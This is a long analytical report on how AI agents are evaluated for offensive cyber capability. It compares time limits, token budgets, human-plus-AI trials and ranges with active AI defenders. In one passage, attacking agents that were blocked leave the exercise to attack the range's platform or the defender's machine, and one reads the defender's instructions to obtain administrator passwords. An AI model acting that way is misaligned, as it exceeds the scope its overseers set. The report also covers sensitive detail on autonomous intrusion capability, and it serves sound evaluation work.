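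Testing at several time limits can still mislead if all of them are too short. GPT-6.2 Astra's completion rate on Zero Energy would have been zero after one, two and four hours, and any of these methods would have forecast zero for the following day. By then the model had solved the range in more than half of its runs. Counting intermediate steps, as AISI does on "The Last Ones", can show that an agent is making progress before it completes a range.

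### Whether more computation only repeats failure

Extra time may not help, because an agent that is stuck after two hours could still be stuck after 40. There is good evidence that this happens. In CyberPersistBench, Chen and colleagues saw agents treat a blocked action as an ordinary error and retry it with small changes instead of looking for another approach. McFadyen and colleagues examined unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and found that between 92 and 100 per cent ended because the model kept giving the same answer, which it would have continued to repeat with more tokens.

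Research on other kinds of work also suggests that extra computation doesn't always help. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of machine-learning research, found that it improved scores on easier tasks but soon stopped helping. On harder tasks, scores levelled off below the best human result. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent's success rate on one set of web-browsing tasks fell from 83.3 to 80.6 per cent when it had eight times the budget. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the test showed no gain from the larger budget.

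The gain from a larger token budget depends on the task and the size of the original budget. In AISI's study, going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised results on software tasks by about 25 per cent. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, and almost none on HealthBench between 16,000 and 10 million. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. Intrusion allows this, since an attacker who tries a login finds out at once whether it works.

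The sceptic's argument is therefore strong for older models and for tasks without feedback, but weak for current models on cyber ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15 hours, so the model cannot have been only repeating itself after the fifth hour.

An attacker whose agent is stuck can also start again. A new attempt helps when success depends on an early choice that the agent may make differently next time. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 31.7 per cent of AgentCyberRange's network tasks in an average attempt, and on 43.9 per cent at least once in three attempts. Liu and colleagues describe a machine that the model failed to take over in one run, using a standard tool, but took over in another with code it wrote itself. If the model had had a 31.7 per cent chance of success on every task in every attempt, it would have succeeded at least once in three attempts on 68 per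 cent of the tasks. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the model could do some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

With a fixed total budget, every additional attempt makes each attempt shorter. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting one long run into ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the share solved rose from 42 to 61 per cent. On TerminalBench it rose only from 66 to 72 per cent, and splitting helped only once the total budget was at least five million tokens. For some of the newest models, one long run did better than ten short ones. They did not repeat this calculation for the cyber tasks, but on "The Last Ones", ten attempts with 10 million tokens each would produce no complete takeover, because every model needed at least 30 million in a single run.

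Very long runs lose this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on a scale like chess ratings. The solutions kept improving, but at the largest budgets, a tenfold increase in tokens helped less than making independent attempts and keeping the best. A sensible attacker would give each run enough tokens to finish a hard task, then start a new run rather than keep extending the old one.

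### Why tokens don't convert into an attacker's calendar time

Agents use tokens at different rates. GPT-5.5 used about 26 million tokens an hour on AgentCyberRange's networks, while GPT-6.2 Astra used about 4.7 million an hour on Zero Energy. Even within AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 used tokens almost three times as fast as GLM-5.1, so the same two-hour limit allowed the two models very different amounts of computation.

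Most of those tokens are probably spent on rereading. An agent usually rereads its accumulated notes and results before every action, and these tokens count towards the budget. If the accumulated text is 100,000 tokens long, rereading it for 500 actions uses 50 million tokens. If the testers' software keeps the text to 20,000 tokens, rereading uses 10 million. How long a budget lasts therefore depends on how the software summarises earlier work.

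Ten agents working in parallel can use as many tokens in one hour as one agent would use in ten hours. Waiting, by contrast, takes calendar time but almost no tokens. An attacker who checks a company's systems once a day for three months, until a new flaw appears, may use less computation than an agent uses in an hour on a range. A test on a static range cannot reproduce that wait, however large its token budget. An intruder who works slowly to avoid notice also takes more days without using more tokens.

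Money is somewhat easier to compare. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so the $16,000 that paid for four weeks of human preparation in the earlier ransomware example would pay for about 95 such runs. They would take two months one after another, but half would finish within 16 hours if the attacker ran them all at once.

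## Tests that gave people and AI tools hours to attack

A time limit affects people and AI agents differently. Someone new to hacking may need several hours just to understand the task, so an eight-hour test can end soon after they begin to make progress. Studies that give people AI tools therefore have to measure more than how many participants finish.

### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level carry out attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Some participants were novices and others were technical users,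 a few of whom had a background in cybersecurity. According to RAND, participants had eight hours, and those with AI used the models as chatbots.

The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical users. Most of the differences in completion rates were not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

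An 18-point difference can be too small to detect in a trial of this size. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 20 per cent finished without AI and 38 per cent with it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 37 points. That result would be consistent with AI giving no help, but also with it nearly tripling the completion rate. The gap between novices and technical users is even less certain, because it combines the errors in two estimates.

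### Help with starting, speed and completion

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, without making them better at every later task.

AI can help attackers in at least three ways. It can help more people get past the first tasks, help people who would have finished anyway finish sooner, and help people finish who would otherwise have failed no matter how long they had.

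In a test with a time limit, the completion rate depends partly on how fast people work. Suppose AI makes everyone twice as fast. A person who would need 12 hours alone now needs six, so they finish within an eight-hour limit and count as an extra completion. A person who would need 40 hours alone now needs 20 and still runs out of time, so the completion rate doesn't show that AI helped them.

The failures on RAND's harder chains are therefore weak evidence that AI was useless on them. They are also weak evidence that AI gave help the test didn't show, because many participants might still have been stuck after another 40 hours. Each participant's progress over time would be the best evidence. Someone who answered a new question in the eighth hour might well have finished in the twelfth, while someone who had answered nothing since the second hour probably needed something other than more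 time.

Speed is also hard to measure. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical users 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. Both figures leave out everyone who failed, which can distort the comparison. Suppose two people in ten finish without AI, in four hours each. With AI, those two finish in two hours each, and two weaker people also finish, in seven hours each. The average time rises from four hours to four and a half, even though AI helped all four.

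In a longer campaign, help getting started could matter more than it did in the trial, because a novice who gets past the first questions can continue the next day. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because of AI. But some of the effect they saw may have been motivation, which a criminal who expects to be paid already has.

The models also refused requests from half of the participants with AI. Of those participants, 40 per cent (one in five of everyone with AI) had to follow up at least three times. Time lost to refusals matters much more in an eight-hour test than in a month-long campaign.

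### RAND's retest with an agent

In 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. RAND reports that the models solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

At least three things had changed since the trial. The models were newer. Claude Code was an agent, so it could carry out steps that a chatbot's user would have to do by hand. The work also no longer depended on a novice to decide what to ask, judge the answers and keep going after a setback.

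The retest cannot show how much each change contributed. To measure that, RAND would also have had to test older models as agents and newer models as chatbots. The software around a model can make a large difference, as the ARTEMIS study found with GPT-5.

RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. The instructions were simple enough to make that a reasonable inference, but RAND did not test it in a second trial with novices. A beginner might stop the agent too early or fail to notice that it had frozen. RAND accepts that some non-technical people would find the installation daunting, though chatbots can help them.

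The retest also doesn't show what the original participants would have done with more time, because it replaced them and their tools instead of extending the time limit. Claude Code would have needed less than an hour whether half of those who failed would have finished in 20 hours or none would ever have finished. The retest does rule out the possibility that participants failed because the challenges were impossible.

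One model also used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. At least one of RAND's results therefore came from a head start, like the one OpenAI's agents got on 19 July from access material that earlier agents had left behind.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

RAND's challenges had known solutions, so participants knew there was something to find. Lin and colleagues tested people and agents on the live university network described earlier, where nobody had planted flaws. They paid ten cybersecurity professionals $2,000 each and compared them with ARTEMIS and six existing AI agents. Participants received an account with a student's permissions, so they did not have to obtain a login first.

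Each valid flaw earned points for severity, from one for a minor observation to eight for a critical flaw, plus points for the difficulty of finding it and for the difficulty of exploiting it. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. A critical flaw rated four for finding and four for exploiting was worth 16 points if exploited and 11.2 (8 + 4 − 0.8) if only confirmed.

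Lin and colleagues tested two versions of ARTEMIS, one using several companies' models and one using only GPT-5. The table gives the four highest totals and the score of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh.

| Participant | Valid findings | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
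| Professional 2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but the ranking depends heavily on the scoring, which gave less than full credit for flaws that were confirmed but not exploited. Professional 4 confirmed most of the flaws they found without exploiting them. With full credit for those, Professional 4 would have come first and ARTEMIS third, based on the difficulty ratings in the study's list of findings. People who found a flaw near the time limit may also have lost credit because they had no time left to exploit it.

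Professional 1 studied the university's network from outside before receiving the machine used for the test. That work did not count towards the ten hours, and Lin and colleagues say it sped up this person's progress. It was a small example of the unseen preparation that gives patient attackers their advantage before they enter a network. It also makes the winning score a poor measure of what someone can do in ten hours without preparation.

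ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals. Two of the better version's 11 reports were invalid, as were five of the other version's 11, including one duplicate. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS found that flaw only when the researchers gave it hints. However, both versions broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page.

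Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The $18 was for the GPT-5 version. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, or about $590 for the ten scored hours, well below the $2,000 paid to each professional. These prices cover only the use of the models, not the wages of the researcher who watched the agents at all times.

GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and none inside a research agent called CyAgent. Codex ended its run as complete after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours, so a longer limit would not have raised their scores. Claude Code refused the task and scored nothing, even though ARTEMIS used some of the same models without any refusals. A zero can therefore reflect a model's safeguards or the software around it rather than a lack of skill.

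With ten people, a few agents and one network, the study was too small for useful statistical tests. Ten other professionals could have produced a noticeably different ranking.

### How the university's defences differed from normal

The university had real defences, including firewalls on individual machines and intrusion detection on systems it considered moderate or high risk. But the IT staff knew about the test in advance, and they manually approved flagged actions that would normally have been blocked.

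The test left out the defenders' response. Suppose a participant triggered an alert in the second hour. In a real intrusion, staff might have disconnected the participant's machine by the third hour and ended the attempt. In the test, the participant could continue to the tenth hour and receive points for everything found after the alert. The scores therefore measure how many flaws people and agents could find when detection had no consequences.

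Because staff knew about the test in advance, it also couldn't measure normal detection times. Staff who expect a test may look more closely at odd activity, or may dismiss it, assuming it is part of the test. A record of when each participant first triggered a flag would still have been useful, since it would show which findings came before defenders had any chance to stop the participant. Participants earned no points for avoiding detection, so they had no reason to slow down to avoid alerts.

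The professionals could use up to ten active hours over four days. Lin and colleagues note that most penetration tests, in which a company pays people to attack its systems, take one to two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 40 to 80 working hours, or four to eight times as many. The real difference may be smaller because penetration testers also spend time on meetings and reports. The professionals could also leave an automated scan running and return for the results, so some of their work happened outside the active hours. Active time did not correlate with success.

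### Hack The Box's 72-hour contest

NeuroGrid, held in November 2025, lasted much longer. Teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty. The organiser, Hack The Box, sells cybersecurity training for people and tests for AI agents. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not.

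| Difficulty | AI teams' solve rate | Human-only teams' solve rate | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 2.40 |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | Not given |
| Medium | Not given | Not given | 3.89 |
| Hard | Not given | Not given | 2.97 |

Three of the 36 challenges were not solved by any AI team. The best AI team solved 32, while the best human-only team solved all 36. Hack The Box takes the lower ratio on hard challenges as a sign that AI was reaching its limit, but ratios are unstable when few teams succeed. If three of the 120 AI teams and six of the 958 human-only teams solve a challenge, the ratio of their solve rates is 4.0. If only two AI teams solve it, the ratio falls to 2.7.

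Unlike the participants in RAND's trial, teams chose whether to use AI. People who can connect an AI agent to a contest may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Across all active teams, the AI teams' average solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it was only 1.7 times as high, at 27 per cent compared with 16 per cent. Much of the 3.2-fold difference could therefore come from casual entrants who soon gave up.

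The reports conflict on the AI teams' overall speed. Hack The Box gives them a 43 per cent speed advantage across all teams that solved challenges, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) says they were marginally slower on average. Both could be right if a few AI teams were very slow, because those teams would raise the average time but hardly affect the medians that Hack The Box used. Hack The Box's accompanying article, *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, says that weaker AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower and often got stuck in loops. The sources agree that the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human-only teams.

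Hack The Box recommends that companies retrain their staff to work with AI, and it sells that training. Its figures may still be accurate, but its claim to have made the most realistic comparison available is hard to accept. The challenges had known answers and no active defenders, and the company could not separate the effect of AI from differences between those who chose to use it and those who did not.

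The limit on AI that Hack The Box saw in November 2025 is also out of date. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the security consultancy Include Security, reports that 16 teams solved every challenge at the 2026 BSidesSF contest. A year earlier, only the winning team had come close. The top ten teams in 2026 had fully automated their work, and most challenges were solved within minutes of release.

### How much each time limit could have hidden

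The time limit could have hidden the most in RAND's trial. Almost everyone scored zero on the harder chains, so AI could have halved the time those chains required without changing the result. Statisticians call this a floor effect. RAND's retest had the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. Claude Code solved every challenge within an hour, so more time could not have raised its score, and the challenges were too easy to show what it could do in a day or a week.

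| Study | Time allowed or used | What more time might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's trial | 8 hours allowed | Completion of the harder chains, with or without AI |
| RAND's retest | Under 1 hour used per challenge | Nothing on these challenges |
| ARTEMIS | 10 active hours over 4 days for professionals | The number of flaws and how far participants got beyond them |
| NeuroGrid | 72 hours allowed | Perhaps the challenges that AI teams left unsolved |

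In the ARTEMIS study, the professionals were still reporting new flaws near the end of their ten hours, so a normal two-week test would probably have found more. But each had already found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator-level access, so ten hours was enough for an attacker who needs only one way in. Because of the time limit, the study shows less about what would have happened next, such as how far a participant could have moved from that machine towards something valuable.

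ARTEMIS might have gained less from extra time. The researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, with up to two hours for each level of hint, and it found each flaw at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore recognising where to look. It also tended to report a flaw and move on without investigating it further, and an agent that does this could spend another 30 hours finding minor flaws.

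NeuroGrid's 72-hour limit probably missed fewer solutions to its easier challenges. Some evidence comes from Hack The Box's separate yearly contest for company teams. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median solution in that contest came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. An eight-hour limit would have missed more than half of the solutions in all three years. These times include sleep and work on other challenges, and the challenges changed from year to year, so the drop in the median does not measure how much faster teams became.

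A longer test may not add much after a fast start. Anthropic describes a contest of several days in which Claude solved nearly half the challenges in under an hour, so the remaining days could at most have slightly more than doubled its score. On Zero Energy, by contrast, ARTEMIS's ten-hour window would have cut off more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the model could help a human attacker, so nobody yet knows what a novice could do with it in ten hours or ten days.

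## Tests in which defenders respond to AI attackers

When Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on a university network, the staff had agreed to let the test continue, so an agent that set off an alert could keep working. A few tests since 2025 have added an opponent, usually a program, that tries to stop the attacker.

### Hardened, monitored, penalised and defended

Testers use the word "defended" for networks with quite different kinds of protection. The owners of a hardened target have reduced its weaknesses before the attack, for example by patching software or limiting what each account can reach. A monitored target records activity and may raise alerts. If the test penalizes alerts, an attacker who is detected loses something, such as points or a turn, even if nobody intervenes. Only an active defender responds to the intruder during the test.

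A test can have any combination of monitoring, score penalties and active defenders. Suppose an agent sets off an alert ten minutes into a two-hour test. With monitoring alone, the agent still has 110 minutes to work. A penalty lowers its score but doesn't shorten that time. An active defender who cuts the agent off 20 minutes after the alert takes away the last 90 minutes.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" has none of the four. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still listed active defenders, defensive software and alert penalties as missing from its ranges. AISI had announced in April that it would move to hardened and defended ranges, because undefended ones would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish the best models from one another. It was already building tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New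 Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, is hardened but has no active defender.

"Hardened" has no fixed meaning either. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both results can be right because the targets differed. Irregular used current, real software and devices in which nobody had planted a flaw. AISI's Zero Energy test used a small simulated network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access.

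Irregular's scores also suggest that skill at attacking and skill at hiding can improve at different speeds. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges on real systems and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, though neither solved any in the hardest class. In a separate set of narrow tasks, the average success rate rose from 85 to 100 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent at evasion. A model that breaks in more often but hides no better gains more on an undefended range than on a defended one. The evidence for this is thin because the set has only 22 tasks, and only a few of them test evasion. Irregular also gives no time limits and mentions no active defender, so its scores don't show how long the model would last against people looking for it.

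*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests an attacking agent that already has a foothold and takes one action per round. After each action, one language model reads the machine's logs and another judges which side won the round. The attacker has between eight and 12 rounds, depending on the scenario, so each detection uses up a good part of its allowance but doesn't remove it from the network. Zheng and Zhu's own attacker succeeded in 79 per cent of runs, compared with 39 per cent for PentestGPT, an older agent, and 22 per cent for Aurora, which plans the whole attack in advance and can't change course after an alert. Success rates fell as the detector became stronger.

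After each detection, the judge tells the attacker what gave it away, which is more help than a real intruder gets. But the researchers left ordinary activity out of the logs that the two stronger detectors read, so those detectors had fewer false leads. The test can show whether an attacker adapts after detection, but it can't show whether an intruder would finish before the defender stopped it, because the two sides take turns and neither gains anything by working faster.

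### How Dynamic Cyber Ranges set up its defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran attacks on the same simulated networks with and without an active defender. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended session. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model that customers can run on their own machines.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics. Others work for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks to armies, governments and companies, and supplied two of the networks in the study. Alias Robotics promotes the results in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* as proof that defenders no longer have to react more slowly than attackers. Both companies therefore benefit if customers conclude that AI defenders work and that simulated networks need them.

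The researchers tried three ways of placing defenders. In the first, a single defender protected one machine on a route the attacker was likely to take. In the second, every machine had its own defender, and the defenders did not coordinate. In the third, one central defender had full control of every machine.

Defenders had a description of the network, administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring systems, while the attacker had little more than a starting address. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the defender also started 30 minutes before the attacker. On MHBench, an open-source platform that supplied the other networks, the two sides ran at the same time, but the defenders finished their first round of hardening in three to 15 minutes. An unopposed attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag.

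The defender's instructions named the machines it had to protect, and it had no other work. It may not have known when the attack would begin, but it had been warned that one was likely, and a company's analysts rarely get such a warning.

### Sixty-minute sessions on MHBench

MHBench sessions lasted 60 minutes. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured on two networks. The single-defender row covers several placements on the larger network, and all rows with a defender cover both models.

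| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A single defender made little difference on the larger network. When it protected one of ten similar web servers, the attacker used the other nine. The published results list a 33 per cent success rate for the defender in one such placement, but the attacker captured 20 flags, as many as with no defender. The 33 per cent represents ten flags that the attacker did not reach with or without the defender.

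The zeros occurred because the defenders blocked almost all traffic to the machines, which on the larger network made every server unreachable. A company that did the same would keep the intruder out but also stop its own staff and customers from using the servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not count lost service against the defender, so the zeros show only that an agent can cut off a small network in time. That is still useful in an emergency, and the central defender cost only $1.31 to $6.41 per session.

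The 60-minute limit also affected how successful a defence looked. On the smaller network, a single Opus 4.6 defender delayed the attacker's first flag from minute 29 to minute 53. The attacker then took four flags in the remaining seven minutes. If the session had ended after 50 minutes, the same defence would have counted as a complete success.

### Longer sessions on the CYBER RANGES networks

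Sessions on the CYBER RANGES networks had no fixed limit. One network imitated a technology company and the other a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. Each row with a defender describes a single session.

| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
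| Two organisations | None | About 48 hours over several sessions | All 15, plus one outside the original plan |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

At the company, the Opus 4.6 defender changed all the staff passwords and blocked more than 6,000 login attempts. But it left the monitoring system's factory password in place, and the attacker recovered one of the new passwords from that system's records. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that the defender tripled the time to compromise. But they also report that the attacker had copied the credentials for the whole company by about hour 4.5, so the 12-hour total greatly overstates how much the defender delayed the most important step.

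The fall from 11 machines to six is also less certain than it looks. The attacker took over 11 machines in its better of two sessions without a defender. In the other, several machines crashed and the attacker took over only six, the same number as against the defender.

Alias2-mini detected the attacker at the company in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. It then failed to change any passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. Schwartau's rule counts both detection time (D) and response time (R). Alias2-mini shortened D but never completed its response, so the attacker did as well as it would have with no defender.

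Opus 4.6 did best on the network of two organisations. It used its 30-minute head start to remove malicious software left over from an earlier intrusion and to tighten the firewalls. It detected the new attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours looking for another way in and found none.

Alias2-mini's session on that network also ended with no machines lost, but the defender contributed little. It put its blocking rules on its own machine and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins kept the attacker out. The same protections were in place in the undefended sessions, where the attacker still took over three machines in the first four hours. With one session per setting, the difference between three machines lost and none could be due to chance.

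That also makes the 48 hours a poor comparison for defended sessions that lasted less than seven hours. The attacker took three machines in a four-hour undefended session and eight in an 11-hour one, so a fair estimate is that the Opus 4.6 defender prevented the loss of between three and eight machines, not the whole network.

According to the study's summary, defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55 per cent. The upper figure comes from the company, where the attacker took six machines with a defender present and 11 without one. The range leaves out alias2-mini's session at the company, in which the attacker lost nothing, and most of the results with a single defender on MHBench.

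Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs and need statistical testing. They told the attacker to work quietly, but it set off thousands of alerts, so they think their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a real intruder. In sessions of more than eight hours, the attacker's software shortened its record of earlier work and lost passwords it had already found, so the attacker repeated some of its searches. Better software could prevent this.

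When blocked, some attacking agents went outside the exercise and attacked the platform that ran the range, or the defender's own machine, until the researchers prohibited this in their instructions. In an early session, the attacker read the defender's instructions on a computer they shared and found the administrators' passwords there. The researchers then gave each side a separate machine.

### Twenty-three attack-and-defence contests

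A test of defenders has to check whether the services still work, because otherwise a defender could win by switching everything off. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, checked this in 23 contests on a Hack The Box platform. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full control of their team's machine, while the attackers had only their target's address, and both started at the same time.

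| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and all services stayed available | 11 | 23.9% |
| As above, and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw about twice as often as attackers broke in. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 50. The advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep services available. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 lost some availability, often because the defending agent had also changed settings that were not vulnerable.

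When defenders also had to keep every intruder out, their success rate was 13 percentage points lower than the attackers'. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap is about −4 to 30 points. Balassone and colleagues describe the result as near-parity, but it is also consistent with a large advantage for attackers.

The strictest measure also denies defenders credit for some machines that attackers never got into. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, but only seven of the other 33 counted as complete defence, because the remaining teams had not patched anything or had lost some availability. If only intrusions mattered, the success rate would be 72 per cent instead of 15. Some of the 33 attackers may have failed for reasons unrelated to the defence, but the contests included no undefended machines for comparison.

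Fifteen minutes was also too short for most attacks with several steps. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People had to redirect some agents during the contests. The first two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of software they urge defenders to adopt in the study's summary. Hack The Box has closed the platform, so nobody can repeat the contests there with newer models.

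### A commercial product that responds automatically

Many companies already have software that can respond to intruders automatically. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR, on a network of eight machines. Both work for Horizon3.ai, and they used its automated testing product, NodeZero, as the attacker. They ran 20 attacks, each lasting roughly one to two hours.

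Language models were used only between attacks, to harden the network for the next attack by changing the product's settings. During attacks, the defender was Microsoft's automatic containment, which can restrict an account it flags as compromised.

In the first and last attacks of each trial, the product detected 86 to 100 per cent of the attacker's recorded actions but prevented at most 15 per cent. Over the whole experiment, automatic containment accounted for at least 98 per cent of the blocks, and the settings the models had chosen accounted for less than 2 per cent. One of those settings, meant to stop credential theft, triggered 55 times, almost always because of ordinary system activity.

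Earlier attacks also affected how the product responded to later ones. In the first trials, alerts built up until the product rated the machines as high risk and stopped the next attacks almost at once, so several attacks in a row produced hardly any results. Prinos and Brush therefore cleared old alerts and released isolated machines between runs, so that each attack would start under the same conditions.

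That is good practice in an experiment, but it leaves out how earlier attempts affect later ones in a campaign. An attacker who fails on Monday and returns on Tuesday would face a product that still has open alerts from the first attempt and is more likely to detect the second. Repeated attempts on the same network would therefore add less to the attacker's chances than the same number of attempts on fresh networks. A patient attacker might wait until the old alerts have been closed.

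The product's behaviour also changed without any new settings. It recorded 111 containment actions during an attack on 18 May and 991 during one on 20 May. A single test of such a product may therefore be a poor guide to how it will respond two days later. When the product acted, it nearly always contained the same account and left the attacker's other accounts alone. Nobody used the machines for ordinary work, and no analysts read the alerts.

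### Employees, false alarms and downtime

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) included simulated employees and penalized defenders for causing disruption. The network had 37 machines, and each attack lasted two hours. The attacker was an automation tool called Lore, not a language model, and it started from a machine that defenders could neither monitor nor disconnect. Defenders could shut down other machines or isolate them from the rest of the network.

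A defender's score was the sum of two penalties, one for machines under the attacker's control and one for machines out of service, so lower scores are better. The table gives the average score with simulated employees present. The direct attacker took the quickest route to a payroll machine, while the exploring attacker moved around more widely.

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
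|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Better of two trained agents | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the exploring attacker, the fixed rule reduced the cost of the attack from 10,875 to 2,050, but the disruption caused by the rule added a cost of 10,107. Human operators reduced the attack cost to 1,806 and added a disruption cost of only 1,069. They caused less disruption mainly because they were better at recognising false alarms. However, only two people faced this attacker, and only three faced the direct one.

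Against the direct attacker, doing nothing had a lower cost than any automated defence. This result depends on the costs Nyberg and colleagues assigned to downtime and stolen data, and a company with more valuable payroll records could reach the opposite conclusion. The fixed rule's cost against the direct attacker was 4,721 without employees on the network and about twice that with them, so a test on an empty network would have missed about half the cost of that defence.

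The researchers chose two hours because an unopposed attack took about that long. A defender who only delayed the attacker by an hour would therefore appear to have prevented much of the damage, even if the attacker could have finished in the third hour.

### How test conditions shift the time asymmetry

The table classifies the main tests by the four features. The university network is the one on which Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS.

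| Test | Hardened before the attack | Monitored | Penalty for alerts | Active defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | No | No | No | No |
| Zero Energy | Yes | Protective software on machines | Not given | No |
| University network | In part | Yes | No | No |
| Zheng and Zhu | No | Yes | Yes, a lost round | No, detection only |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, MHBench | No | Yes | No | Yes |
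| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, CYBER RANGES | For 30 minutes, by the defender | Yes | No | Yes |
| Balassone and colleagues | No | By the defending agent | No | Yes |
| Prinos and Brush | A few settings | Yes | No | Yes, automatic containment |
| Nyberg and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |

An active defender makes a test more realistic in one respect, but it can reverse the time asymmetry. Marlow Freight's six security staff work a combined 48 hours a day and look after 4,000 computers, which gives them 43 seconds per computer per day. The central defender on MHBench's larger network had an hour for 30 machines, or two minutes per machine per hour, which is more than 60 times Marlow's rate. When every machine had its own defender, the defenders worked a combined 30 hours during a one-hour attack.

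The defender in a test also has fewer distractions than a real security team. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which security teams received at least 24,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent came from real attacks. At 24,000 alerts, that is two or three real ones a day. On the network of two organisations, Opus 4.6 received 4,157 alerts in the first 32 minutes of the attack, and it had been set up to expect an attack. The attacker also had to begin without the weeks of study that a patient intruder can do before entering a network.

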